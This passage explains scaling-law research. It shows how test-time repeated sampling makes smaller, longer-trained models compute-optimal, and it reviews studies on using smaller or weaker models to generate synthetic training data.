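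In April 2026, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the Chinchilla formula to repeated sampling. For a model with $N$ parameters, $D$ training tokens and $k$ samples per question, they fit

$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}, \qquad 6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \quad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}.$$

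$L$ is the average of $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ over the questions, so lower is better. The other letters in the formula are constants fitted to experiments, and the two limits are the budgets for training and inference. If the developer uses both budgets fully, then $D = C_{\text{train}}/6N$ and $k = C_{\text{inf}}/2N$. A larger model reduces the second term but increases the last two, because the budgets then allow fewer training tokens and fewer samples. The Chinchilla formula lacks the last term, so adding it always makes the best model size smaller.

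Roberts and colleagues also fitted a second version that predicts coverage directly. They assumed that success rates follow a beta distribution whose mean and spread depend on the model's prediction error. In both versions, the optimal model is much smaller and trained for much longer than under the Chinchilla rule, and the difference is larger in the second version.

To check the predictions, they fitted both versions to 85 existing models and trained 21 more on far more tokens per parameter. The first version's predictions for these new models were off by 2.8% on average and the second's by 8.4%. They then compared the best of the new models with the best conventional ones at equal training and inference budgets. The new models had higher coverage on all eight tasks, five of which appear here:

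| Task | Small model trained for longer | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37M parameters) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| SciQ (science questions) | 1.20% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |

LAMBADA is the clearest comparison because the 455M model's training matches the Chinchilla rule. By the budget formulas, the 455M model had about 21 training tokens per parameter and was allowed two samples, while the 37M model had about 3,100 tokens per parameter and was allowed 27. The scores on SciQ and ARC-Easy are too low to be useful in practice, although fine-tuning raised them. After fine-tuning on the answers, an 84M model reached 66.8% on SciQ, compared with 57.6% for the best conventional model. The best number of training tokens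 per parameter was somewhat lower after fine-tuning, but still far above the Chinchilla rule.

All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so recommendations for models of ordinary size are extrapolations. The results measure coverage, and as Emadi notes, they don't include the work of picking the right sample, which a developer without a checker would have to do. The inference formula counts only parameter FLOPs per token and assumes that answers have the same length at every model size. For long reasoning, where reading the KV cache takes most of the time, it would greatly overestimate how many samples a small model can generate within the budget. Developers who expect short answers and have a reliable checker have the best reason to follow the recommendation.

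### Training data from smaller models

Small models can also produce training data. Developers often have a strong model write solutions to problems, keep the solutions with the right final answer and train another model on them. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) asked in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* whether a small model would be a better source of solutions than a larger one for the same compute. They drew three solutions from Gemma 2 9B for every one from Gemma 2 27B.

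At the smaller of the two budgets tested, the 9B model's solutions to MATH problems had 11% higher coverage than the 27B model's and included 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. The rate of right answers reached by faulty reasoning was also 7% higher. Models trained on the 9B data were still usually more accurate, and even the 27B model improved more when trained on the 9B model's solutions than on its own. When the two models supplied equal numbers of solutions, the 27B data was better, so the 9B data's advantage came from its quantity.

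The smaller model's advantage also came from using reference answers to check the solutions. Without them, more than 65% of the solutions from each Gemma model were wrong, and data from the 27B model gave slightly better results, even after a language model had filtered the data. The cheaper of two Gemini models kept its lead without reference answers, but it could generate 35 solutions for the price of one from the more expensive model.

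Later studies disagree about how much a teacher model's strength matters. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9% on code and 2.6% on mathematics, although R1 itself had the higher average score. Two months later, *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) used problems from the same collection and got the best results with the newest version of R1 and the worst with QwQ-32B. The two studies trained different models and, unlike Bansal and colleagues, did not compare teachers at equal compute.

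More recent studies extend the question to pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that a weaker teacher could improve a stronger student during pretraining, and that making the teacher larger or training it for longer sometimes made the student worse. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (October 2026) had a model rewrite part of the training text and counted the compute used for rewriting. The best share of rewritten text rose with the compute budget, because rewriting came to need little compute relative to training. At $10^{22}$ FLOPs, a model trained on 32% rewritten text outperformed the model that had done the rewriting.
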